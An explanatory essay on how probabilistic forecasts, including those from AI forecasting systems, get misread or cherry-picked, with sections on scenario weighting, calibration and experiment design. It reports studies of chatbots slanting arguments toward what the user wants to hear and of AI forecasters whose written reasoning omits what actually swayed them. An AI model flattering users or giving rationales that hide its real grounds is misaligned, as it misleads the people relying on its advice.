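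By November, energy prices had risen sharply again. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected inflation of 4.9% for the second quarter of 2027, closer to April's Scenario C than to Scenario B. This doesn't prove that Scenario B was a bad forecast in April, partly because the Bank had never called it a forecast. Nobody can score the April scenarios, because the Bank didn't give them probabilities. If it had given Scenario C a 30% chance, people could eventually compare that probability, along with many others, with what happened.

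*Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*, a press release that day from the Resolution Foundation think tank, led with the central projection, although the Bank had also published an adverse scenario with inflation of 5.5% at the end of 2027. A central figure may give people an obvious number to quote. But 4.9% was dramatic enough for a headline anyway, so the contrast with April is only weak evidence of this.

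The Bank still publishes fan charts, despite Bernanke's advice, and its own chart experiment found that people understood them reasonably well. But the fans now show only the size of its past forecast errors, and no longer show whether officials think inflation is more likely to be too high or too low. The scenarios show which risks worry the officials, but have no probabilities. A reader can get the chance that inflation will exceed 5% from the fan chart, but that figure leaves out the officials' judgment about current risks.

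### How scenario synthesis works

Scenario synthesis estimates afterwards how much weight each scenario deserves. Tobias Adrian and colleagues developed the method in 2025, and *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the Bank's April scenarios.

The method starts with a reference distribution, which gives the probability of every outcome without assuming any particular scenario. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or market prices. For inflation, Brignone and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the probabilities that British firms gave for various inflation rates in a survey.

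The next step is to turn each scenario into a distribution of its own, because inflation could differ from the published path even if the scenario's assumptions held. These distributions are densities, meaning curves that are higher where outcomes are more likely. A computer then combines them into a mixture:

mixture(*x*) = *w*A × density A(*x*) + *w*B × density B(*x*) + *w*C × density C(*x*)

Here *x* is a rate of inflation, and the three weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The computer looks for the weights that bring the mixture closest to the reference distribution. Finally, analysts check whether the mixture misses any part of that distribution, which would suggest they need another scenario.

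In the original method, the central projection must get at least as much weight as any scenario. The Bank's staff removed that rule because the April report had no central projection.

In the best match, Scenario B had nearly two-thirds of the weight, C had one-third and A had almost none. Brignone and colleagues report that this mixture covered 99% of the risks to inflation, meaning that 99 out of 100 outcomes drawn at random from the reference distribution would look statistically consistent with the mixture. Without Scenario C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%.

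The 99% figure applies only to three overlapping parts of the reference distribution, which together run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It excludes the lowest and highest tenths of outcomes, so it doesn't show how well the scenarios cover the extreme cases that often matter most.

Scenario A's weight of almost zero doesn't mean that it was almost impossible. Its inflation path was similar to Scenario B's for the first year, so one of the two may have been enough to match that part of the reference distribution. Brignone and colleagues tried several reference distributions and concluded that all three scenarios are necessary to cover the risks. With the survey of firms alone, though, dropping A should make little difference because it already had almost no weight.

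### Different references give different weights

The weights depend on the choice of reference distribution. In the house-price example, suppose the central bank cuts interest rates in one scenario but not in the other. The average change in prices is +3.3% with a cut and zero without one, and the standard deviation is 4.9 points in both scenarios. If the reference is the AI system's overall forecast, with a mean of +2%, the best match gives the rate-cut scenario a weight of about 60%. Using the forecasts from the other two systems discussed earlier, with means of +1% and +3%, gives very different weights.

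| Average change in the reference forecast | Weight on the rate-cut scenario | Chance that prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 30% | 42% |
| +2% | 60% | 35% |
| +3% | 90% | 28% |

A difference of two points between the reference forecasts triples the weight on a rate cut, because the two scenarios overlap so much. An owner who wanted to call a rate cut nearly certain could choose the third system as the reference without making an error in the calculation.

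The Bank's staff also applied the method to forecasts of interest rates, using market prices as the reference. Scenario C got 40% of the weight, and A and B shared the rest. The scenarios covered 94% of the risks in the upper part of the distribution with C included, but only 41% without it. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one is about inflation and the other about interest rates. But a journalist could cite either one to report that the Bank's staff gave Scenario C a 33% or a 40% chance.

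Both would be misquotations, because the weights measure how useful each scenario is for matching someone else's forecast. Brignone and colleagues point out that officials may disagree with the reference distribution, or may weight the scenarios differently for reasons the method does not account for. They published the weights on 16 July, two and a half months after the headlines about 6.2%.

An AI system is in a better position than the Bank because it already has an overall forecast to use as the reference. It can also estimate the chance of a rate cut directly. If its direct estimate is 30% but the synthesis gives the rate-cut scenario a weight of 60%, the overall forecast and the scenarios are inconsistent, and the system should correct this before publishing.

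### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

When a scenario has no stated probability, people may judge how likely it is from its name. RCP8.5 is a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate scientists prepared for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. The number refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Its developers presented it as one of four pathways for research, not as a forecast, and it was near the top of the range of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy.

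Many researchers and journalists called the climate scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". The phrase can mean "a world without new climate policies" or "what will happen if we carry on as we are", and the second meaning makes RCP8.5 sound like the most likely future. The IPCC had used the label in 1990 for the highest of its four emissions scenarios.

In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to label the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which was increasingly implausible. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They asked scientists to say how likely different scenarios were, so that policymakers wouldn't have to guess.

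Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year. They pointed out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it, and argued that it was still useful for planning up to 2050. Very high emissions are also worth studying even if they are unlikely, because the damage could be severe and the climate might respond more strongly than expected.

Researchers could have done all of this research with the scenario labeled "high emissions, unlikely", and the label would have made it harder to present the results as a prediction. It would also have made it harder to dismiss a study simply for using the scenario, since the scenario would already have been labeled unlikely.

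### "AI 2027" as a dated prediction

A date in a title can have the same effect. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and then far surpass humans. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

Many people took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. At the time, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AI of this kind, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having happened, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028. The most likely year can still be unlikely. For example, 2027 could have a 20% chance and every other year less, which leaves an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

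The authors had published forecasts alongside the scenario, but the title was much easier to repeat. In November 2025, they added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians. When they changed their forecasts to later dates that winter, some news coverage treated this as a delay to a predicted date.

Their forecasts have since moved sharply the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive probably in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. Before this, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

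A critic can still quote the later dates from last winter, and a supporter can quote the new ones as proof that the title was right. Neither quote would show how likely the whole story is, because the probabilities given are only for the arrival of certain abilities. The story also includes many specific events, such as China stealing an American company's most advanced AI model in February 2027. AI could surpass human researchers in 2027 without this theft, so the full story must be less likely than its main event.

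### Putting probabilities on the stories

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by choosing scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping. The house-price forecast already contains four:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| The central bank cuts rates, and prices hold steady or rise | 45% |
| The central bank cuts rates, but prices fall | 15% |
| The central bank doesn't cut rates, but prices hold steady or rise | 20% |
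| The central bank doesn't cut rates, and prices fall | 20% |

The probabilities add up to 100%, and the two scenarios with falling prices add up to the overall 35%. The system can still explain how each scenario might happen, as long as it presents the details as examples. "Prices could fall because of forced sales, for instance" allows for other causes, so the 20% still applies. A title such as "No rate cut and falling prices: 20%" would also put the probability in the part that people are most likely to repeat.

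This layout can still mislead, because the forecaster decides how finely to divide the possibilities. Suppose the system split the first scenario into small, medium and large price rises, with a 15% chance each. The scenario with no rate cut and falling prices would then be as likely as any other on the list. A buyer could truthfully call it one of the AI's two most likely scenarios, although the overall chance of a fall in prices would still be 35%. The system should therefore put the overall probability first and divide the scenarios the same way whatever the answer is.

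## Asking again and choosing among forecasts

Users can cherry-pick among forecasts even when an AI system presents each one well. An owner who dislikes a 35% chance of falling prices can keep asking, change the question or try another company's system, and then quote the answer they like best. No wording or chart can prevent this, because the quotation is accurate and readers never see the other answers.

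### The lowest of ten answers

Suppose the system's answers to the house-price question scatter around 35% in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the owner asks several times and keeps the lowest answer, its average value is

35 − 5 × *c*

where *c* is how far the lowest of that many random draws from a bell curve typically lies below the centre, in standard deviations. For ten draws *c* is 1.54, so the lowest answer averages about 27%. A buyer who keeps the highest of ten gets about 43%.

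| Times asked | Owner's lowest answer, on average | Buyer's highest answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 41% |
| 10 | 27% | 43% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |

Most of the gain from asking again comes from the first few attempts. Alexander's forecast about colds cost $8, so ten answers at that price would cost $80, which is very little compared with the price of a house.

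This does less damage than some of the misreadings described earlier. If the true chance is 35%, quoting 27% gives an expected Brier score of 0.234, compared with 0.2275 for quoting 35% and 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the owner and the buyer can each cite the same system for figures about 15 points apart.

Changing the question can move the number much further than asking the same question again, and it doesn't depend on luck. Suppose the house-price forecast were the same for every year and the years were independent. There would be an 88% chance that prices fall in at least one of the next five years, but a 19% chance that they are lower in five years than today. A buyer could correctly quote the 88% and an owner the 19%.

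Some systems even suggest changing the question. According to Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, then proposed a follow-up with a softer threshold, such as a 25% reduction by 2035. Such a suggestion is as useful to someone who wants a higher number as it is to someone who wants to understand the project's prospects.

### How much the answers vary

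The 5 points in this example are realistic. Murphy's system typically varied by about 3 points between runs with one set-up and 9 with another. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports less variation in forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 points for every model. But some forecasts varied much more. Over six runs, a DeepSeek model never changed its answer for 43% of the trials, but its answer jumped between 0% and 100% for another 21%. A user could get either answer for that 21% by asking a few more times.

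Smaller models may answer less consistently. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), two answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average for models that ran locally. If such answers follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten would be 11 to 14 points below the mean on average.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure. A model made three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and differences between repeated calls accounted for about 4% of the variance, with the rest coming from differences between the responses. That can still be enough for cherry-picking. In a set of probabilities with an overall standard deviation of 25 points, 4% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 5 points between calls, the same as in the house-price example.

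Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities contradict each other. For example, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. An owner could therefore try adding harmless-looking background to the question until the forecast becomes more favorable.

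*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether AI models follow three rules of probability when they answer real forecasting questions. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 100%, a broad event should be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and the same event should get the same probability however the question describes it. When the researchers asked the related questions in separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The study used only ten scenarios per rule. Two of the three models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the newest systems may do better.

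Trying another system can change the answer more than rewording the question does. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives four systems' probabilities that Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026: 75%, 45%, 43% and 19%. The shares closed below $300. Much of the disagreement came from differences in the evidence each system had found. The report behind the 75% described a record high on 13 May but left out the close of $297.84 on 18 May, which the other three mentioned. Cao and colleagues chose this case to showcase their own system, which gave the 19%, so it probably overstates how much systems usually disagree.

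Users can't always tell from the written rationales why two answers differ. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from the prompts of a small forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast substantially, the written reasoning did not change to match. When the researchers inserted made-up articles instead, the reasoning did not reflect the articles' influence only 2.9% of the time. A rationale will therefore probably show the influence of alarming articles that a buyer pastes in, but it may not show that an owner left such articles out.

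### Calibration after selection

Calibration doesn't protect users against any of this, because it describes a whole set of forecasts and people quote only some of them. Take the thousand cities with a 35% forecast, where prices fall in 350. Suppose prices fall in 200 of the 400 coastal cities and 150 of the 600 inland ones. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but the rate is 50% on the coast and 25% inland. An estate agent who quotes the 35% only to buyers on the coast is therefore using badly miscalibrated forecasts.

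Selection causes this problem only when it is correlated with the forecasts' errors. If the agent chose cities by the first letter of their names, the forecasts would stay calibrated, apart from chance. But choosing the most welcome answer is nearly always correlated with the errors. For example, the lowest of ten answers is usually lowest partly because it was too low.

The same thing can happen when someone chooses between two calibrated systems. Suppose one system has data on whether incomes in a city are falling, and the other has data on whether builders have too many unsold homes. Of 400 cities, 100 have neither problem, 100 have only the first, 100 have only the second, and 100 have both. Prices fall in 20 of the cities with neither problem, in 40 of the cities in each group with one problem, and in 60 of those with both.

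The system that uses income data forecasts a 30% chance that prices will fall in each of the 200 cities where incomes are steady, and prices fall in 60 of them. It forecasts a 50% chance for each of the other 200, and prices fall in 100. The other system is calibrated in the same way. An owner who always quotes the lower of the two forecasts will quote 30% for 300 cities, where prices fall in 33%, and 50% for 100 cities, where they fall in 60%. Both quoted figures are therefore too low, even though both systems are calibrated.

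Someone who already knows the outcomes can choose examples that are much more misleading. From the thousand cities, a buyer could list 20 where the system gave a 35% chance of a price fall and prices fell, and present them as proof that it always underestimates the danger. An owner could list 20 where prices rose to argue that it always overestimates the danger.

People can also choose forecasters by their results. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions from prediction markets, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it after an adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would still look significantly better at the usual 5% level. A company that entered many versions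 of its system and advertised only the best would benefit from the same luck.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2018, deals with some of these selections. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. For every group *g* on a chosen list, and every probability *v* that the forecaster gives,

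P(event | forecast = *v* and the case is in *g*) ≈ *v*

Ordinary calibration is the same requirement with a single group that contains every case.

A developer can achieve this by correcting the forecasts after the system makes them. Software checks past results for every combination of group and probability. If it finds one where the forecasts are off by more than a set tolerance, it shifts those forecasts to match how often the event happened, then checks again. For the thousand cities, it would change the 35% forecast to 50% on the coast and 25% inland, which lowers the average Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.2125. The process eventually stops because each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't go below zero.

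After this, the estate agent gains nothing by quoting only the coastal forecasts. But the developer must choose the groups in advance and have enough past cases in each. In a group of 100 cities with a 35% forecast, chance alone typically moves the share of falls by about 5 points, so small groups give unreliable corrections. Multicalibration also doesn't stop an owner from asking ten times and keeping the lowest answer, because the system produces each answer without information about how it will compare with the other nine.

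No correction can help with the buyer's list of 20 cities, because it includes only cities where prices fell. Every 35% forecast on the list was followed by a fall. To be calibrated on such a list, a forecaster would have to give every fall a 100% chance, which would require knowing the future. The only good reply is to publish the forecasts and outcomes for the other 980 cities.

### Chatbots that favour the user's view

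The owner may get a welcome answer without searching for one, because many AI systems lean towards what the user seems to want, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. If the owner first mentions hoping that prices will hold up, even the first answer may be slanted.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how this affects people's decisions. Its 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares, predicting a company's earnings, or deciding how much to give to a stranger. After reading each task, they said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

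The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side.

Even so, the conversations brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

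The deliberately sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user. It removed most of the benefit of using a chatbot, leaving the gap between people about the same as without one. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but it did not outweigh whatever brought them together in either version.

Conlon and Schwardmann think decisions converged mainly because the chatbot gave people information. Decisions converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. People may also have learned to discount flattery, since those who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

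This is good news for people who consult an AI system to make a decision, but it is less reassuring about cherry-picking. Many participants could earn a bonus for a good decision, they had one short conversation per task, and nobody asked them to persuade anyone else. An owner who wants a paragraph to send to a doubtful buyer could copy the supporting arguments, which are the majority, and leave out the rest. A forecasting company could reduce this risk by giving the system only the question, without the conversation in which the user revealed a preference, though the experiment did not test this.

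### Averaging many runs

A system can make repeated asking less rewarding by averaging several runs before it answers. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation of its answers from 5 percentage points to 1.6. If an owner then asks ten times, the lowest answer will be about 33% instead of 27%.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, such as missing the same piece of news. An owner can't exploit that kind of error by asking the same system again, but can still look for another system that makes different errors.

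Averaging also tends to improve accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain this with a standard identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

If three forecasts give a 28%, 35% and 42% chance that prices will fall, and prices do fall, the forecasts' average squared error is 0.4258. The squared error of their average, 35%, is lower, at 0.4225. The difference of 0.0033 equals the forecasts' average squared distance from 35%, so the more the forecasts differ, the further the error of their average falls below their average error.

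Repeated runs of one model give similar forecasts, and so do similar leading models. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but contributed most to the combination because its forecasts were less like the others. The sample was small and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the exact combination matters less than the general advice to mix different models. Combining their forecasts would also leave the owner with fewer separate answers to choose from.

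*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found less benefit from combining forecasts. In a contest to predict how business ventures would do, combinations of forecasters rarely beat the best single model. But no one could be sure which model was best until the results were in. Before then, a user choosing one of 20 models might well pick a worse one, or the one whose forecast they liked most.

Asking a language model to choose the best run is a poor substitute for averaging. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system of that name, tested this with ten runs per question. The chosen forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 of a run picked at random. A model that looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for evidence to settle them did better, with a score of 0.1125.

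Developers need to choose how they will combine forecasts before they see the results. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built successful forecasting bots. Some bots combined two predictions and one combined 54, using averages, medians or weights. A company that tried several of these methods on the house-price question and published the most striking result would be doing the same as the owner. Even careful developers can introduce bias by checking selectively. One builder mostly reviewed answers that differed sharply from those of human forecasters, and so could have missed errors in answers that matched the human view.

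### Showing how much the runs differ

Readers may also want to know how much the runs disagreed, because two forecasts of 60% can rest on very different evidence. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, represent this with a distribution over the probability itself. Two such distributions can both average 60%, one with a standard deviation of about 7 points and the other with a standard deviation of 20. Their software, trained on past outcomes and on how much human forecasters disagreed, turns a single forecast into such a distribution. The distribution's width predicted the size of errors better than the language model's stated confidence did.

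How a system presents this information affects how easily people can misuse it. If it prints "Our runs ranged from 27% to 43%", the owner and the buyer can each quote the number they prefer without asking ten times. "About 35%; single runs typically differ from this by about 5 points" is just as honest and has no low or high figure to copy. It also shows that a quoted 27% could easily have come from one unusual run.

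### Fixed questions and dated records

To stop people from adjusting the date or threshold, somebody has to fix the question before anyone sees an answer. A public list could include one standard question about house prices for each city, with a named index, a start date and an end date. People could still ask their own questions, but others could compare the answers with the forecast for the standard question.

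Showing the answers to nearby questions together would make an odd choice of threshold more obvious. For house prices, the system could always show three probabilities together, such as a 9% chance of a fall of more than 5%, a 35% chance of any fall, and a 28% chance of a rise of more than 5%. This gives people more numbers to quote, but if a homeowner quotes only the 9%, anyone who replies can copy the full set from the same few lines.

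Asking the nearby questions together also makes the answers more consistent. When Filbry and colleagues put their related questions in one chat instead of several, the share of scenarios with contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were very consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten tests, such as whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to pass some of the tests, it did no better on the others and its forecasts became no more accurate. Showing nearby answers together is therefore mainly a way to stop people from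 exploiting contradictions.

A dated record with a permanent link makes it harder to cherry-pick forecasts once the outcomes are known. Each entry should give the exact question, the date, the version of the system, the number of runs and, later, the outcome. The company also has to keep the forecasts that turned out badly. With a complete record, anyone can check whether the buyer's 20 cities are typical of the thousand. In the tournament that Dhawka and colleagues studied, every bot posts its forecast and rationale publicly under the question, so its builder can't quietly drop a bad one.

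Private runs are harder to record because publishing all users' questions would invade their privacy. A company could instead print a count on each forecast, such as "tenth answer to this question from this account". This would reveal repeated asking from one account, which is the easiest way to cherry-pick, but a determined user could open another account or go to another company.

### An open comparison

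Bright Line Watch's page of political forecasts shows AI forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, with links to the Metaculus questions. Questions stay on the page after they are settled or cancelled, so readers can see the forecasts that failed as well as those that succeeded. If someone quotes only the most alarming of the three AI forecasts, anyone can look up the other two.

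The forecasts on the page are also hard to compare fairly because they have different dates. Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June, FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July, and the Metaculus figures from 11 August. A difference between Mantic and Metaculus might come from eight weeks of news rather than a disagreement. The page states these dates and marks questions that changed after the forecasts, but someone who copies two numbers can easily omit the dates.

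The experts answered questions about only six of the events, so for the rest readers can compare the AI systems only with each other and with Metaculus. Some events have two expert figures, the plain median and a version adjusted for the experts' past pessimism, and a reader can quote whichever is more convenient. Readers can also search all the AI rationales by keyword, which helps them check a claim but also find a paragraph that supports one they have already made.

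Some of this is easy to improve. The companies could all run their systems on the same day, and the page's publisher could print the date next to each probability instead of in a note at the top. The publisher could also choose the main expert figure before the results come in and put the other in the details.

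## How to test whether a format resists selective reading

Researchers have tested few of the formats suggested so far on people who want a particular answer. Such a test requires a measure of how much readers' interpretations differ because they want different answers, an experiment that gives them reasons to want those answers, and enough participants to detect differences between formats.

### The reading gap

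The reading gap is the difference between the probabilities that two groups with opposite wishes take from the same forecast, less the difference that remains without it. It puts a number on the criterion that Dieckmann and colleagues proposed in 2017, which was how much a display encourages motivated reasoning. For owners and buyers:

reading gap = (*B* − *O* with the forecast) − (*B* − *O* without it)

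Here *B* is the buyers' average belief about the chance that prices fall, and *O* is the owners'. Subtracting the second difference removes any disagreement the two groups had before they read the forecast, since the format can't have caused it. A negative gap would mean that the forecast brought them closer together.

The figures in this table are invented. The forecast is again a 35% chance of a fall, and the average error is how far the two groups' beliefs are from 35% on average.

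| What people see | Owners | Buyers | Reading gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 48% | 52% | – | 15 points |
| "House prices are uncertain" | 48% | 52% | 0 points | 15 points |
| "Prices will change by about +2%" | 13% | 17% | 0 points | 20 points |
| "Prices will change by −4.7% to +8.7%" | 28% | 42% | 10 points | 7 points |
| "There is a 35% chance that prices fall" | 31% | 40% | 5 points | 4.5 points |

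The first two formats have no reading gap, but one gives readers no information and the other misleads owners and buyers equally. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy along with the gap. If a company rewarded a model only for a small gap, it would train the model to write uninformative forecasts.

It is best to measure accuracy for each reader separately, because one owner's error can cancel another's in an average. If the forecast is calibrated, the squared distance between a reader's belief and 35% is the amount that misreading adds to their expected Brier score. If beliefs within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, that scatter adds 0.04 on average, while wishful reading in the bare-range example adds only about 0.005. These readers would do better to ignore the forecast and always answer 50%, which would add 0.0225. A format that reduced ordinary confusion could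 therefore help them more than one that closed the gap between groups.

This way of measuring accuracy assumes that readers know nothing useful beyond the forecast. An experiment can come close to meeting that assumption by hiding the city's name.

### An experiment with opposite stakes

The closest precedent is an experiment in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011). Mayraz showed 12 price charts to each of 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, finance or business. The charts were adapted from real share prices but labelled as wheat prices, and the students predicted the price on a later day. Some students were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and others were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

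Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did (standard error £123), on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Mayraz assigned the roles at random, so prior beliefs can't explain the difference. The difference was £635 on the charts that students found more uncertain and £269 on the others.

The £452 shift is hard to convert into probabilities without knowing how uncertain each student was. If a typical student's uncertainty had a standard deviation of £1,800, the shift would change the probability of the price exceeding a mid-range value by about 10 percentage points. A stake of a few pounds could therefore plausibly produce a gap of that size, though these students were interpreting a chart without a forecast.

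A test of forecast formats could run as follows:

1. Participants read a few facts about an unnamed city and estimate the chance that house prices there fell in a particular year. The experimenters already know the answer, so they can pay people straight away.
2. A coin toss makes each participant an owner, who gets £10 if prices didn't fall, or a buyer, who gets £10 if they did.
3. Participants see the forecast in one of two formats, again chosen at random, or see no forecast.
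4. They estimate the chance of a fall again, and separately report what the forecast said.

The first estimate comes before the coin toss so that the stake can't affect it. The last step needs both questions because people can repeat a number without believing it, as the women who saw icon arrays of survival rates did. The experimenters should also use at least two forecasts, such as a 35% and a 65% chance of a fall, in case a format pushes everyone towards one outcome.

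Half the participants should also earn money for accurate estimates. An owner who answers 20% may believe it, or may only be favoring their own side because a wrong answer has no consequences. If paying for accuracy shrinks the gap, some of the gap came from favoring a side or from carelessness.

A gap that remains when readers are paid for accuracy is harder to interpret. Mayraz raised the largest accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 and found no reduction in bias. van der Weele (2022) describes four experiments in which 1,116 people tried to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Higher pay for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when accuracy depended on effort. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four common reasoning errors, offering no reward, an ordinary reward or a very large one for good answers.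 Students offered the very large reward took 40% longer, but their answers improved little or not at all. Payment may therefore help most with a long rationale, which a careless reader can go back and check, and least with a bare range, where rereading doesn't settle the question.

The payments can distort the answers by encouraging people to hedge. A cautious owner, who already gains if prices hold up, might overstate the chance of a fall to win the accuracy bonus if prices drop. Thirteen of Mayraz's students admitted misreporting their predictions, and including them reduced the difference from £452 to £390. Experimenters can remove this incentive by choosing at random whether to pay each person the stake or the accuracy bonus.

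The second is the explanation of the scoring rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a leading method of paying people to report honest probabilities and found that giving them information about the incentives made their answers less truthful. It may be safer to tell participants that honest answers earn the most on average, and to show the formula only to those who ask.

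A ten-pound stake is much weaker than a mortgage, but real owners and buyers already differ in their beliefs about prices. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes a design that accounts for such differences. Participants answer a factual question with the figure they consider equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the truth is above or below that figure, and judge whether its source is truthful. Participants consider both messages equally likely to be right, so if owners trust "prices rose by more than you think" more than "prices rose by less", their prior beliefs about prices can't be the reason. Because the design measures trust in a message, it would supplement the experiment with random stakes, not replace it.

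### Quoting, remembering and retelling

A reader can fully understand a forecast and still quote it selectively. In a quotation task, owners and buyers each choose a passage of up to 25 words, or a rectangular crop of a chart, to support their side, without altering its contents. New readers with no stake then see only that excerpt and estimate the chance of a fall.

The score is the difference between the estimates of people who saw owners' excerpts and those who saw buyers' excerpts. Suppose the two groups answer 15% and 60% when the forecast is a bare range, and 33% and 38% when it is a sentence with both probabilities. The range then scores 45 points and the sentence scores 5. Experimenters should also report the most misleading excerpt, because one post can reach more people than all the others.

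Kause and colleagues used a similar sequence of communicators and listeners, and participants in the guardrail experiments were asked to make misleading charts. None of these studies randomly assigned participants opposite stakes in the same forecast.

In the recall task a week later, participants report the forecast's probability from memory and say what they now believe. They shouldn't know about the task in advance, since Zimmermann's students remembered bad news when they expected to need it. A general invitation to a second survey would be enough. If one in five people don't return, the experiment has to start with 25% more participants. The experimenters also need to check that owners and buyers drop out at similar rates, because a buyer who disliked the forecast may be less willing to come back.

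The last task is to pass the forecast on in a voice message, as participants did in a study by Graeber and colleagues. Those speakers were paid more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. In this test, half the speakers could have that incentive, while the other half could be paid for moving listeners towards their own side. Comparing the two groups would separate deliberate selection from ordinary forgetting.

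The share of information lost in retelling is

1 − (difference after retelling ÷ difference in the original)

Measuring how much information retelling loses takes at least two different forecasts. If people who read a 65% forecast give answers 24 points higher than people who read a 35% forecast, but the gap is only 12 points among people who hear the forecasts retold, retelling has lost half the information. In the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, retelling made reliable forecasts sound less reliable and unreliable ones sound more reliable by similar amounts, so the average reliability rating stayed the same.

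### Why the test needs about 2,000 people

Suppose a company wants to know whether replacing a bare range with a probability cuts the reading gap from 10 points to 5, as in the table. It needs four groups: owners and buyers who see the range, and owners and buyers who see the probability. Measuring each gap also requires owners and buyers who see no forecast, but comparing the two gaps does not, because the difference between these owners and buyers is subtracted equally from both gaps.

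With *n* people in a group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the group's average belief has a variance of 20²/*n*. The cut in the gap combines four such averages, and their variances add up:

standard error of the cut = √(4 × 20²/*n*) = 40/√*n*

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimated cut must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true cut has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, making 2.8 in all. So

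*n* = (2.8 × 40 ÷ 5)² ≈ 502

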